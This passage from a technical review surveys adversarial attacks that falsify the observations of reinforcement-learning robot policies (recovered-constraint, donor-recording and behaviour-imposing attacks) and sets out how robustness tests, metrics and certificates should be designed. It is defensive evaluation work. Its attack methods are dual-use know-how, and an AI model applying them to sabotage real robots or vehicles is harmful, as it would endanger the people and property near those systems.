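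A simpler attacker could push the robot towards any observation unlike those in the recordings. Fan and colleagues tried three versions of this attack, using the surrogate's gradients. On the car and drone tasks, the attack based on the recovered constraint did more harm than the best of these versions in 9 of 12 conditions. The remaining 3 were the same conditions in which it had done less harm than random noise.

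### Recordings from a different policy

The recordings can come from a policy other than the one under attack. Fan and colleagues paired 11 target policies with "donor" policies that had learned the same task separately, and attacked the targets using the donors' recordings. At the median, the resulting cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings. Withholding recordings of a deployed robot therefore offers little protection if an attacker can get recordings of another safe robot that does the same task.

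The attack also looked less reliable in this experiment. With the targets' own recordings, it did more harm than random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions, compared with 12 of 15 in the main experiment. With the donors' recordings, it did so in 25 of 33. The main experiment used one policy per task, so its success rate may depend partly on which policies it included.

Some of the failures occurred on Car-Run, where violations are so rare in normal driving that the method couldn't recover a useful constraint from the targets' own recordings. Attacks built from a donor's recordings raised one target's cost from 4.9 to 102.4 and another's from 0 to 129.8, with ε = 0.10. An attacker whose first set of recordings fails can therefore try another.

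### A robot on a track

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot that had learned to drive around an indoor track. A separate network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy receives these along with the robot's measured speed and turning rate. The attacker altered these 130 numbers, which requires access to the robot's perception software. Fan and colleagues did not alter the camera image or try to attack the camera itself.

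Each run lasted up to 300 steps. The cost is the percentage of steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus any steps it missed because it had left the track. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Source of gradients | Runs that left the track | Average cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0 |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0 |
| Action difference, squared distance | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7 |
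| Action difference, divergence | Surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8 |
| Recovered constraint | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2 |
| Estimated cost | Victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5 |
| Action difference, squared distance | Victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9 |
| Recovered constraint | Victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9 |

Five runs with random noise are few, but the contrast with 17 exits in 19 runs is too large to put down to chance. In a stronger test with ε = 0.2 and the victim's gradients, exits also occurred in all nine runs, compared with none of the nine under random noise.

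With the victim's gradients, the attack using the recovered constraint and the action difference attack both drove the robot off the track every time. With the surrogate's gradients, the action difference attack lost more than half its effect, while the constraint attack lost about a fifth. A plausible reason is that a perturbation that greatly changes the surrogate's action may change the victim's only slightly or harmlessly, whereas one that pushes the surrogate in a dangerous direction is more likely to affect the victim too.

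Fan and colleagues spread these runs over four sessions on two days without alternating the attacks, so changes in the robot or the room could have affected the totals. In each of the four same-session comparisons with an action difference attack that used the surrogate, the constraint attack had the higher average cost. All the evidence comes from one robot on one track.

### Hardened policies and a larger budget

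Fan and colleagues also attacked Liu and colleagues' released hardened policies, using ε = 0.10. The table compares these results with the highest cost that any of Liu and colleagues' five attacks caused on Car-Circle at ε = 0.05. The first column of costs shows averages over five policies for each training method, and each cost in the other columns comes from one policy.

| Training | Car-Circle, worst of five older attacks, ε = 0.05 | Car-Circle, new attack, ε = 0.10 | Drone-Run, new attack, ε = 0.10 |
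|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2 | 96.8 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 103.5 | 71.9 | 259.2 |
| Maximum-cost attacks | 9.0 | 65.1 | 108.2 |
| Maximum-reward attacks | 2.2 | 66.6 | 210.3 |
| Smoothness penalty, action difference | 126.3 | 56.1 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty, maximum cost | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty, maximum reward | 99.3 | 31.3 | Not tested |

Fan and colleagues left out the last policy on Drone-Run because it earned almost no reward even without an attack.

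On Car-Circle, training against maximum-cost or maximum-reward attacks seems to have lost most of its benefit, since costs rose from single figures to about 65. But both the attacker and the budget changed between the two tests. Liu and colleagues trained their car policies with a budget of 0.05 and their drone policies with 0.025. The notes published with their code list each released policy's training method but not its budget. If the released policies were trained with the published budgets, the new attack had twice the training budget on the car and four times on the drone, so no guarantee from training would cover it.

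Running the new attack at ε = 0.05 and the older attacks at ε = 0.10, all on the same released policies, would separate the causes. Fan and colleagues also ran their attack at 0.05, but they list the costs for hardened policies only at 0.10.

Both papers used random noise, which gives a partial answer. For the three Car-Circle policies trained on noise or attacks, Liu and colleagues measured costs between 0 and 2.1 with ε = 0.05, and Fan and colleagues measured costs between 0.1 and 15 with ε = 0.10. Doubling the budget ε can therefore raise the cost even with the same attacker.

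The smoothness rows also suggest that the budget matters more than the new method. Even with twice the budget, the new attack did less harm to all three of those policies than the older attacks had, so it is not simply stronger. It may still have found weaknesses in the adversarially trained policies that the older attacks missed.

Those rows also cast doubt on the most impressive defence in the table. Fan and colleagues report that a smoothness penalty computed with maximum-cost attacks reduced the Car-Circle cost from 96.8 to 0.8, or to 7.5 when the attacker used the victim's gradients. Yet policies trained the same way averaged a cost of 91.1 under the older maximum-cost attack at half the budget. The standard deviation over all five policies and their episodes was only 17, so it is unlikely that any of the five was safe. The released policy probably resists the new attack but is still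 vulnerable to an attacker who has its critics.

On Drone-Run, the adversarially trained policies' higher costs do not show that training made them less safe than the undefended policy, because the new attack worked badly on the undefended drone. Random noise with the same budget did about twice as much harm to that drone. When the attack used the victim's gradients with the recovered constraint, it raised the undefended drone's cost to 267, higher than the cost of any adversarially trained policy in the table.

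The owner of the recordings can also corrupt them before release. Fan and colleagues added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. On Drone-Circle, this made the attack less harmful in 14 of 15 conditions, though it also made the recordings much less useful for legitimate purposes. A policy trained to imitate the clean recordings scored 740, while policies trained on the corrupted ones scored at most 387. But on Drone-Run with the two smaller budgets, corrupting the recordings made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as harmful.

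### Imposing a chosen behaviour

An attacker may want to cause a specific behavior rather than just any safety violation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of steering a self-driving car to a particular shop. Such an attack need not lower the car's reward or break any safety limit.

Earlier attacks of this kind needed the policy's parameters. In *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker also learns what behaviour to impose from thousands of labels that compare pieces of behaviour. Yamabe and colleagues use recordings of the desired behaviour instead. Their attacker trains against the running victim, together with a second network D(s, a) that learns to tell the victim's behaviour from the recordings. D is close to 1 when the behaviour looks like the victim's, and the attacker's reward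 at each step is

−log D(s, a).

The attacker's reward rises as the victim's behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the recordings. As with the learned attacker, training needs no gradients from the victim. In one version, the attacker doesn't see the victim's actions either, and judges behaviour only by how the state changes. Yamabe and colleagues call this "no-box" access, but the victim still has to run throughout the attacker's training, so an attacker with only old recordings of the victim could not use this version.

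The experiments tested whether the attack could make simulated robot arms that had learned one task do the opposite, with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per coordinate. The table gives the average reward on the imposed task for six of the ten tasks.

| Imposed task | Policy trained for it | Random noise | White-box, one step at a time | No-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,036 |
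| Open a window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 557 |
| Close a drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,626 |
| Open a drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,445 |
| Pull a handle | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 4,193 |
| Lock a door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,906 |

Under attack, an arm trained to open a window closed it almost as well as an arm trained to close it, but the attack could not make a window-closing arm open the window. Yamabe and colleagues attribute such failures to how much the two behaviours differ. The white-box attack had access to the victim's parameters and the desired action at every step, but it did worse on all six tasks because it did not plan ahead. The no-box attack did almost as well as a version with access to the victim's actions, probably because the simulator is deterministic and the action can be inferred from the change in state. The attack is less effective on policies that take images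 as input.

Adversarial training with ATLA hardly helped. The best attack earned a reward of 4,270 for closing the window, compared with 4,505 against an undefended policy. ATLA trains a policy against attackers who try to reduce its reward, but this attacker's goal was to close the window. The smoothness penalty in SA-PPO doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, and it reduced the best attack's reward to 485.

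Yamabe and colleagues proved a bound on the attacker's gain that holds for every target behaviour. The bound weights a change in the action at step t by γᵗ, so early changes matter most. They therefore weighted the smoothness penalty the same way. The resulting policies resisted the attacks about as well as SA-PPO on most tasks, and their average reward on their own tasks was 28 percent higher than SA-PPO's. Closing a drawer was an exception: the attacker's reward was 4,860 against the new method and only 4 against SA-PPO, though the SA-PPO policy had also lost about half the reward on its own task.

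Smoothness was a much better defence here than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where cars broke their limits despite the penalty. This may be because the attacker has to change the actions more here. Making an arm open a window instead of closing it takes very different actions over many steps, whereas a car already driving just below the speed limit needs only a little more throttle to exceed it.

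## How should a test be designed and reported?

A policy's apparent safety depends heavily on who tests it and how. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, notes that apparent robustness in earlier studies of defences depended strongly on the evaluation protocol. A sound test has six steps.

1. Define a safety violation in terms of the true state.
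2. State what the attacker wants, what it can read, how much it can change and when.
3. Justify the budget ε in physical units.
4. Freeze the complete system that will be deployed.
5. Run many different attacks, each tuned to the policy under test.
6. Report the worst result beside the result without an attack.

The first four come before any attack because a tester who has already seen results can choose a definition or a budget that makes the policy look safer.

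### Defining the violation

A test has to count violations using the simulator or a separate instrument, because the policy's own readings may be false. Suppose the speed limit is 10 m/s and an attacker lowers the reported speed by 2 m/s. A car travelling at 11 m/s then reports 9 m/s, and a count based on its readings misses the violation. Fan and colleagues count violations from the robot's true motion. On their Run tasks, for example, a step counts as a violation if the robot is more than 2 units from the middle of the corridor or moves faster than 1.5 units per second.

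Testers should also justify their choice of safety threshold. For their wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues set the limit on turning rate at the 95th percentile of the unattacked policy's turning rate, so about 5 percent of normal driving exceeds it. Another 4.2 percent of normal steps broke the speed limit, so the robot broke a limit on about 9 percent of steps with no attacker present. Setting the turning limit at the rate where the robot starts to slide or tip would measure danger rather than departure from normal driving.

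### Stating the threat

A test report should state what the attacker needs, because the label "black-box" is too vague. Fan and colleagues compare attacks by whether the attacker needs the policy's gradients, its critics, queries to it, a written safety rule, recordings of behaviour, or a practice environment. A tester can answer yes or no to each of these six points.

A test should also specify the attacker's aim precisely, since attacks that lower reward may leave a robot safer than before. It should specify timing just as precisely, because an attacker who falsifies every reading poses a different threat from one who acts every hundredth step, even with the same ε.

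Physical units matter because many policies rescale their inputs, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation. If speed has a standard deviation of 4 m/s and distance has one of 20 m, a limit of ε = 0.05 on the rescaled inputs lets the attacker change speed by 0.2 m/s and distance by 1 m. It is clearer to set each sensor's limit in its own units and explain where the limit comes from, such as the largest error that the vehicle's other sensors would miss.

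Research papers rarely do this. Andam and colleagues kept the budgets of earlier papers so that their results would be comparable. That is a good reason in research, but an operator learns little from those budgets about a particular robot. Some inputs have no units, such as the 128 numbers that represented each camera image on Fan and colleagues' robot. Nobody can tell what a change of 0.1 in one of those numbers means without finding images that produce it.

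### Freezing the whole system

A deployed controller usually contains more than the policy network. It may rescale inputs, average recent readings, reject suspicious ones or cap the speed. The test should include all of these parts, with the settings and memory they will have in deployment.

The attack also has to account for any filter applied to the policy's actions. Fan and colleagues attacked a MetaDrive controller with its speed filter attached, but the action difference attacks they used for comparison used gradients through the network only. A filter can undo the effect of a perturbation that appears harmful when only the network is considered, so such an attack may fail where one that accounts for the filter might succeed.

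*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents an open-source testing library with the same limitation. The library perturbs the observation, applies a defence, then passes the result to the policy, but its attack function receives the policy and not the defence. One defence replaces each observation with the average of the last three. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a SAC policy under a projected gradient descent attack kept 59 percent of its unattacked score without a defence and 75 percent with the averaging.

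An attacker who knew about the averaging could do better by adding the same error to each reading. If it adds ε to three readings in a row, their average is wrong by ε. If it adds ε, subtracts ε and adds ε again, the average is wrong by only ε/3. The improvement from 59 to 75 percent may therefore be partly because the attacker didn't know about the averaging.

Evaluators should also test defences without an attacker, because a defence can do harm on its own. In a highway driving task, attacks barely affected an undefended SAC policy's score. When Mohan and colleagues added a detector that replaces suspicious observations with an earlier one, the score fell to about 16 percent of normal.

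### Building a varied suite

No single attack is reliably the strongest, as the results on simulated robots showed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also reports that smoothness-based defences did not hold up against stronger attacks. A test suite should include at least random noise, gradient attacks, attacks that raise cost, attacks that raise reward, learned attackers, and perturbations calculated on a copy of the policy.

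Each attack also needs tuning for the policy under test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* ran the same 432 configurations of the PA-AD attack against six defences and found that settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. Copying settings from a paper may therefore produce a weak attack, and earlier papers often did not publish their settings or the range they had searched.

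Starting conditions also matter, since a policy may have little room for error from some of them. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026) searched for initial pushes that made a well-trained LunarLander policy crash or drift out of view, without falsifying any observations. It used random sampling, an evolutionary search and a search that mutates promising cases. The evolutionary and mutating searches found distinct clusters of failures, while random sampling showed that pushes down and to the right were especially dangerous. A tester can combine this kind of search with observation attacks by starting the attacked episodes from conditions that the policy already handles poorly.

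### When gradients mislead

A gradient attack can fail because the policy is robust or because its gradients are uninformative, and readers cannot tell which from a table of results.

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, give an example with image classifiers. They trained some networks in the ordinary way, by showing them the correct label, and others by reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement-learning network picked a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right, which made it a policy with one-step episodes. They also trained versions of both kinds on adversarial images.

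The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy without an attack was 86 to 91 percent for every training method. The stronger gradient attack, APGD, adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack changes random patches of the image without using gradients. The attacks' budgets may differ, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

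| Training | Standard gradient attack | Stronger gradient attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial images | 5.0 | 24.9 | 19.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial images | 48.6 | 36.3 | 32.4 |

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, makes reinforcement learning look like a powerful defence. The other two attacks show almost no benefit unless the training also included adversarial images. The standard attack also gives the wrong ranking, with plain reinforcement learning first, when it ranks well behind both kinds of adversarial training under the other two attacks.

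Results elsewhere in the same paper show that the standard attack missed perturbations within its own budget. That budget limits the total size of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If none of them changes by more than 16/255, the total size is at most

(16/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.48.

In the test by Zou and colleagues, every change within a limit of 16/255 on each number also fits within a total budget of 3.5. When they ran projected gradient descent with the total budget, the network trained by reinforcement learning was right 65.5 percent of the time. With the limit on each number, accuracy fell to 4.2 percent. The search of the larger set caused far fewer errors than the search of the smaller set inside it.

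Zou and colleagues traced the failure to gradients that keep changing direction. Over the course of an attack, the cosine between one gradient and the next was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. If an attack takes two steps of length 0.3 at an angle θ, its distance from the original image is

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.3² × cos θ),

which is 0.57 when the cosine is 0.8 and 0.38 when it is −0.2. Over 250 steps, an attack whose steps partly cancel makes little progress.

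The harmful perturbations still existed, and an attacker could find them using another network. Perturbations calculated on the ordinary network cut the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.3 percent, while those calculated on a network trained by reinforcement learning left it at 48.8 percent.

These networks explored by choosing a random label half the time, and robot policies may have different gradients. Gradient attacks have worked well on many policies trained by reinforcement learning, including the Pong players, whose scores fell to the minimum. But a critic's gradient can be misleading in a similar way. On Fan and colleagues' robot, the critic's cost estimate was nearly flat within the budget, and following its gradient mainly slowed the robot down, so it usually stayed on the track.

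### Warning signs

Several patterns suggest that an attack is weak or the test is broken.

- **A gradient attack does no more harm than random noise.** With the same budget, an attacker who chooses its errors should beat one who draws them at random.
- **An attacker with less access does more harm.** Someone who can read the policy's parameters can also run any attack that does not need them.
- **One gradient step beats ten.** On LunarLander, the one-step attack left a DQN policy with 79 percent of its score and the ten-step attack left it with 85 percent. Mohan and colleagues take this to mean that one step is enough to cross a decision boundary. It may also mean that ten steps changed the action more reliably without making it worse, in which case neither attack looks for harm.
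- **A larger budget does less harm.** Every perturbation allowed by the smaller budget is still available, so the true worst case cannot improve.
- **An enormous budget does not break the policy.** If an attacker can report almost anything and the policy still does well, either the attack is failing or the policy hardly uses its observations.
- **Nothing changes the score.** The PPO policy that Mohan and colleagues tested on the highway task scored exactly 1.000 times its normal score in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, including defences that ruined the SAC policy on that road. A policy that always takes the same action would produce this result. Feeding the policy random observations would show whether its actions ever change.

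None of these proves a mistake, but each calls for another attack before anyone reports that the policy is robust.

### Metrics and their traps

Fan and colleagues measure four things. If episode i has Cᵢ violations in Tᵢ steps, they are as follows.

| Metric | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Episode cost | Average of Cᵢ | Falls if episodes end early |
| Violations per step | Sum of all Cᵢ divided by sum of all Tᵢ | Misses a crash that ends the episode without counting as a violation |
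| Termination rate | Share of episodes that end before the time limit | Misses violations that do not end the episode |
| Reward | Sum of task rewards | Can rise as safety gets worse |

Episode cost is the hardest of these to interpret because it combines how often the robot breaks the rule with how long it survives. On Drone-Circle, raising the attack budget ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased violations from 0.092 to 0.264 per step and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 percent. Shorter episodes have fewer steps in which violations can occur, so the total per episode eventually fell, from 54.8 at ε = 0.05 to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. Someone who read only the totals would conclude that the drone was safer under the larger attack.

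The drop also means that the attack did not find the highest possible total cost, since an attacker with a budget of 0.10 could have used the perturbations allowed at 0.05. The attack was designed to push the drone towards states that its own model scored as unsafe.

One remedy is to count the steps left when a run ends early as violations, as Fan and colleagues did for their wheeled robot. Under their attack, the median run lasted 93 of 300 steps. A robot that leaves the track at step 93 misses 207 steps, so at least 69 percent of the 300 steps count as violations even if it never drove too fast.

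Violations per step has the opposite weakness. In the MetaDrive simulator, a collision ends the episode but adds no cost. A car that crashes immediately while driving below the speed limit therefore scores zero on both cost measures, and the crash shows up only in the termination rate.

An average doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes. An average of 12 speeding steps per episode could mean 12 in every episode, or 600 in one episode out of 50 and none in the rest. For serious events such as collisions, the share of episodes with at least one is easier to interpret. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which are unsuitable for such events because they leave out the worst quarter of episodes. A policy that crashed in a fifth of its episodes could have the same interquartile mean as one that never crashed.

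A report should give reward alongside the safety measures, because reward alone can mislead. On Drone-Run, reward rose from 829 to 964 as a growing attack budget made the drone less safe.

Summary scores also need care, because a policy can get a tolerable score and still fail completely within the tested range. Mohan and colleagues plot reward against the attack budget ε from 0 to 0.05, measure the area under the curve, and divide it by the area for the unattacked policy. A policy that keeps its full reward up to ε = 0.025 and has none left at 0.05 would score 0.75, assuming straight lines between the measured points.

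Dividing by unattacked reward also distorts the results of a bad policy. On LunarLander, the PPO policy scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently doing better than it did without an attack. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness, because the policy was already close to random. When the unattacked reward is small, a slight change in reward can change the ratio greatly, and with one defence this policy scored −16.6.

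### How many episodes are enough?

Many of the experiments on safety use 50 episodes per attack. Suppose none of them contains a violation. If the true share of episodes with a violation is p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If a policy completes 50 test episodes without a violation, the test rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only violation rates above about 5.8 percent. A policy that fails in one episode out of 20 could still pass. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes 299 episodes without a violation, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes nearly 3,000.

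Physical tests are usually much smaller. Fan and colleagues' robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 runs with random noise. By the same calculation, the true rate of leaving the track could be as high as 14 percent without an attack and 45 percent with random noise, so the runs do not show that the robot is safe under noise.

The calculation assumes independent episodes. If the simulator, the policy and the attacker are all deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, then all 50 episodes are identical. The starting states have to vary between episodes, and every attack should be tested on the same set of starting states so that none gets an easier set.

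The 5.8 percent figure also applies only to the attacker in the test. Running more episodes makes the estimate for that attacker more precise, but it doesn't measure how the policy would perform against a stronger one. When computing time is limited and the first attackers have caused no failures, trying more attackers is often a better use of that time than running more episodes.

When a tester tries many attackers, the worst result can overstate the harm because of luck. Suppose 2,328 attackers each cause violations in 10 percent of episodes on average, and a tester runs each of them for 50 episodes. By luck alone, the worst one would very probably show violations in 26 percent or more. With 1,000 episodes each, as in the tests by Andam and colleagues, it would show about 13 percent. Testers can correct for this by picking the worst attacker on one set of episodes and measuring it again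 on a new set. Otherwise a policy that faced 2,000 attackers will look worse than an identical one that faced 50, even if the extra attackers were no stronger.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* also offers conditional value at risk, a less strict measure than the single worst result. It averages the worst share α of the results, so with α = 1 percent and 2,328 attackers it would average the worst 23. The paper recommends larger values of α for less critical uses, where the worst case may be too pessimistic. A safety test against a deliberate attacker should still report the worst case, because the attacker chooses which attack to use.

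### The price of a thorough test

Learned attackers take a lot of computation because the tester has to train them again for every policy. Andam and colleagues reported the computation used for their 2,328 attackers, and the figures given here are for one policy on one simulated robot.

| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 |
| Learned attacker | 600 | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 432 | 172 |
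| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Comparing eight training methods on one robot took about 11,056 CPU-hours, and comparing them on three robots took about 33,168. With every core busy, a 64-core machine would need about one week for the first comparison and three weeks for the second. These figures exclude the computation for training the policies and for running the preliminary attacks used to select them. Training one of the policies took only two to three hours.

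The policies were also tiny and used no camera. A search this wide would take far more computation for a policy that processes images. It would be impossible on a physical robot, because each attacker would need thousands of real runs.

Testers can save effort by starting with attacks that need little computation, such as random noise or a few gradient steps. If these cause violations, the policy has failed and there is no need to train many attackers. Only a policy that survives them needs the full search. It also helps to record how the worst result changes as the number of attackers grows. If it is still getting worse when the computing time runs out, the search was too short, and testers should state this in the report.

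### Three testing tools

Shared software can make tests easier to repeat, but it can't make a test stronger than the attacks the user runs. Three recent tools differ mainly in what they leave the user to supply.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool with more than 60 tasks, including robot arms, walking robots and nine tasks with safety limits. The tool can disturb the observation, the reward, the action or the environment. It separates two settings that other papers often confuse. In the "in-training" setting, the disturbance is present during both training and testing. In the "post-training" setting, it appears only in testing, so the policy has had no chance to adapt to it. When Gu and colleagues added random noise to a HalfCheetah robot's observations or actions, performance fell faster in the post-training setting. The post-training setting is the one for testing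 a finished policy, including a policy trained with its own perturbations.

The tool's main observation tests use random noise. The one adversarial example gives a large language model a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and asks it for a false state. This lowered the reward of a four-legged robot more than uniform noise from the same range did, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. But the language model does not train against the policy or follow its gradients, so it is a weak substitute for an attacker that does. Users can plug in their own attacker. The tests of safe reinforcement learning disturb the action and the safety cost that the learner receives during training, but do not falsify the observed state of a finished policy.

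RoAd-RL is closer to the subject because it tests finished policies and supplies three gradient attacks: the one-step method, projected gradient descent, and a method that changes only the two most influential inputs at each step. All three try to disturb the next action. The library lacks learned attackers, attacks that try to increase safety cost, and attacks that take the defence into account. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. The library can record terminations and safety violations, but the published comparison of 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence reports only reward.

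Gimitest is the least restrictive tool, but it also supplies the least. It wraps a simulator and runs the user's code before and after every step and reset. That code can read the policy's internals, replace its observations, change the environment and log the true state, so a tester could build any attack described so far. Gross and colleagues demonstrate only one observation attack, the one-step gradient method, on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They mark the states in which the attack changed the policy's action, but a changed action doesn't show that the car failed to reach the top. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation for a suite of 2,000 attackers.

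| Tool | Observation attacks demonstrated | What a safety tester has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-Gymnasium | Random noise, language model | Gradient, learned and cost-seeking attacks |
| RoAd-RL | Three gradient attacks | Learned, black-box and cost-seeking attacks, and attacks that allow for the defence |
| Gimitest | One-step gradient attack | Nearly all attacks, and a way to run them in parallel |

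Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack because both expose a policy's sensitivity to its inputs. That is reasonable for a general testing tool, but reports then need careful wording, because "passed adversarial testing" could mean only that a policy survived random noise. Many policies in the earlier experiments did so but failed against a stronger attacker with the same budget.

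## Can a proof replace an attack?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push a result past a stated limit. It gives an upper bound on the worst case, whereas an attack gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack raises a policy's safety cost to 12 and a certificate limits that cost to 40, the worst possible cost is between 12 and 40.

The conclusion depends on the safety limit κ. If κ is 10, the attack has already shown that the policy is unsafe. If κ is 50, the certificate has shown that it is safe, and further attacks within the same budget are pointless. If κ is 20, the policy's safety is still undecided, because neither a failed attack nor a failed proof is conclusive. The tester then needs a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

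A proof can replace attacks only if it gives a figure below κ and its assumptions match the system in use. Few existing certificates meet both conditions.

### Bounds that hold for any policy

The simplest certificates use only a few numbers about the policy. For example, the bound behind the smoothness penalty limits the lost reward to 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times D, where D is the average share of action probability that the attacker can move.

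The constant comes from multiplying two worst cases. The attacker changes the action on a share D of steps, which comes to D/(1 − γ) changed actions after discounting. Each change can lower the discounted return by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

Zhang and colleagues gave the constant as 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max. With R_max = 1, the correction by Andam and colleagues raises it from 6 to 8 when γ = 0.5, but only from 19,802 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99. Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest D in any state with the average over the states that the policy visits without an attack, so a few fragile states that it rarely reaches no longer make the bound too loose to be useful.

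Liu and colleagues derived a similar bound on safety cost. For a policy that meets the limit κ on true observations, it is

C(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m × [ 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ] × [ p + γ/(1 − γ) ].

Here C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the largest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. L measures how sharply the policy reacts to a false observation, so that one at distance ε from the true observation shifts at most a share Lε of the action probability.

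Take γ = 0.99, C_m = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1 and κ = 0. The three factors are then

- 2LεC_m = 0.1,
- 100 + 1,980 = 2,080,
- 0.1 + 99 = 99.1,

and their product is about 20,600. But a policy that breaks the rule at every step has a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is about 200 times the largest possible cost, so it rules out nothing.

The bound falls to 100 when Lε is about 0.0025. With L = 1, that is a budget one-twentieth of 0.05. Guaranteeing a cost of at most 5 requires an Lε of about 0.00023, so the attacker could move only about 0.023% of the action probability.

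Liu and colleagues argue from the p in a one-step version of the bound that a policy should stay away from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but p hardly affects the bound. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0 reduces the bound by only 0.1%, because the other term in the bracket is 99.

Some of the excess comes from the proof. If safety cost replaces negative reward, Andam and colleagues' corrected bound limits the added cost to 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 for the same policy, which is 20 times tighter but still useless. Liu and colleagues' bound also can't cover a policy that always takes its top-rated action. When a false observation changes that action, all the probability moves to the new action at once, so no finite L exists.

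### Bounds computed from the network

A tighter approach is to work out what a particular network can output when its input is known only to within ε. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) did this for deep Q-networks in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a method they call CARRL.

The crudest version passes an interval through the network one layer at a time. If a reading of 3 may be off by up to 1, the true value lies between 2 and 4, and so does the output of any unit that copies it. If the network then subtracts one such unit from another, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 because it treats the two units as independent.

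Everett and colleagues keep track of such links by giving each unit linear upper and lower bounds. The units are ReLUs, which output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the bounds are exact. If z may lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the output lies between the parallel lines

[u/(u − l)] z and [u/(u − l)] (z − l).

With l = −1 and u = 3, these are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75, so the unit's output is uncertain by 0.75 even when z is known. A larger ε leaves more units undecided and widens the final range. Calculating the exact range is NP-complete, so it is too slow for a robot that has to act at every time step.

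The calculation gives a range for the value of each action, and CARRL picks the action whose range has the highest lower end. If braking is worth between 4 and 6 and accelerating between −10 and 9, CARRL brakes and certifies that braking is at most 9 − 4 = 5 worse than the best action for the true state.

The certificate applies to the network's own estimates of value. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct values, which nobody can check for a real robot. Kumar, Levine and Feizi object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a guarantee on estimated values does not guarantee the reward the agent actually receives. The values are also estimates for one action followed by good behaviour, as in the critic-based attacks, whereas a real attacker keeps altering the observations.

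The user chooses ε in CARRL, so the method doesn't compute a certified radius. If the attacker's budget exceeds ε, the guarantee no longer holds, though the method may still help. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the work, random noise of up to 0.25 cut a pole-balancing policy's reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. The guarantee didn't cover this improvement, because the noise could be five times the assumed ε. The network had only two layers of four units.

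Images are harder because they have thousands of inputs. For an Atari game, *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes a version of CARRL that lists the possible true states and runs the network on each.

### Adding noise on purpose

Kumar and colleagues certify whole episodes without analyzing the network's internals. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in training and in use. If an attacker shifts the observations slightly, the distribution of the policy's inputs then changes little.

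The guarantee limits the attack over the whole episode. Square every change the attacker makes to every coordinate at every step, add the squares, and take the square root. The result may not exceed B. If an episode succeeds with probability at least p without an attack, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.95 and B = σ, for example, the guarantee is 74 percent.

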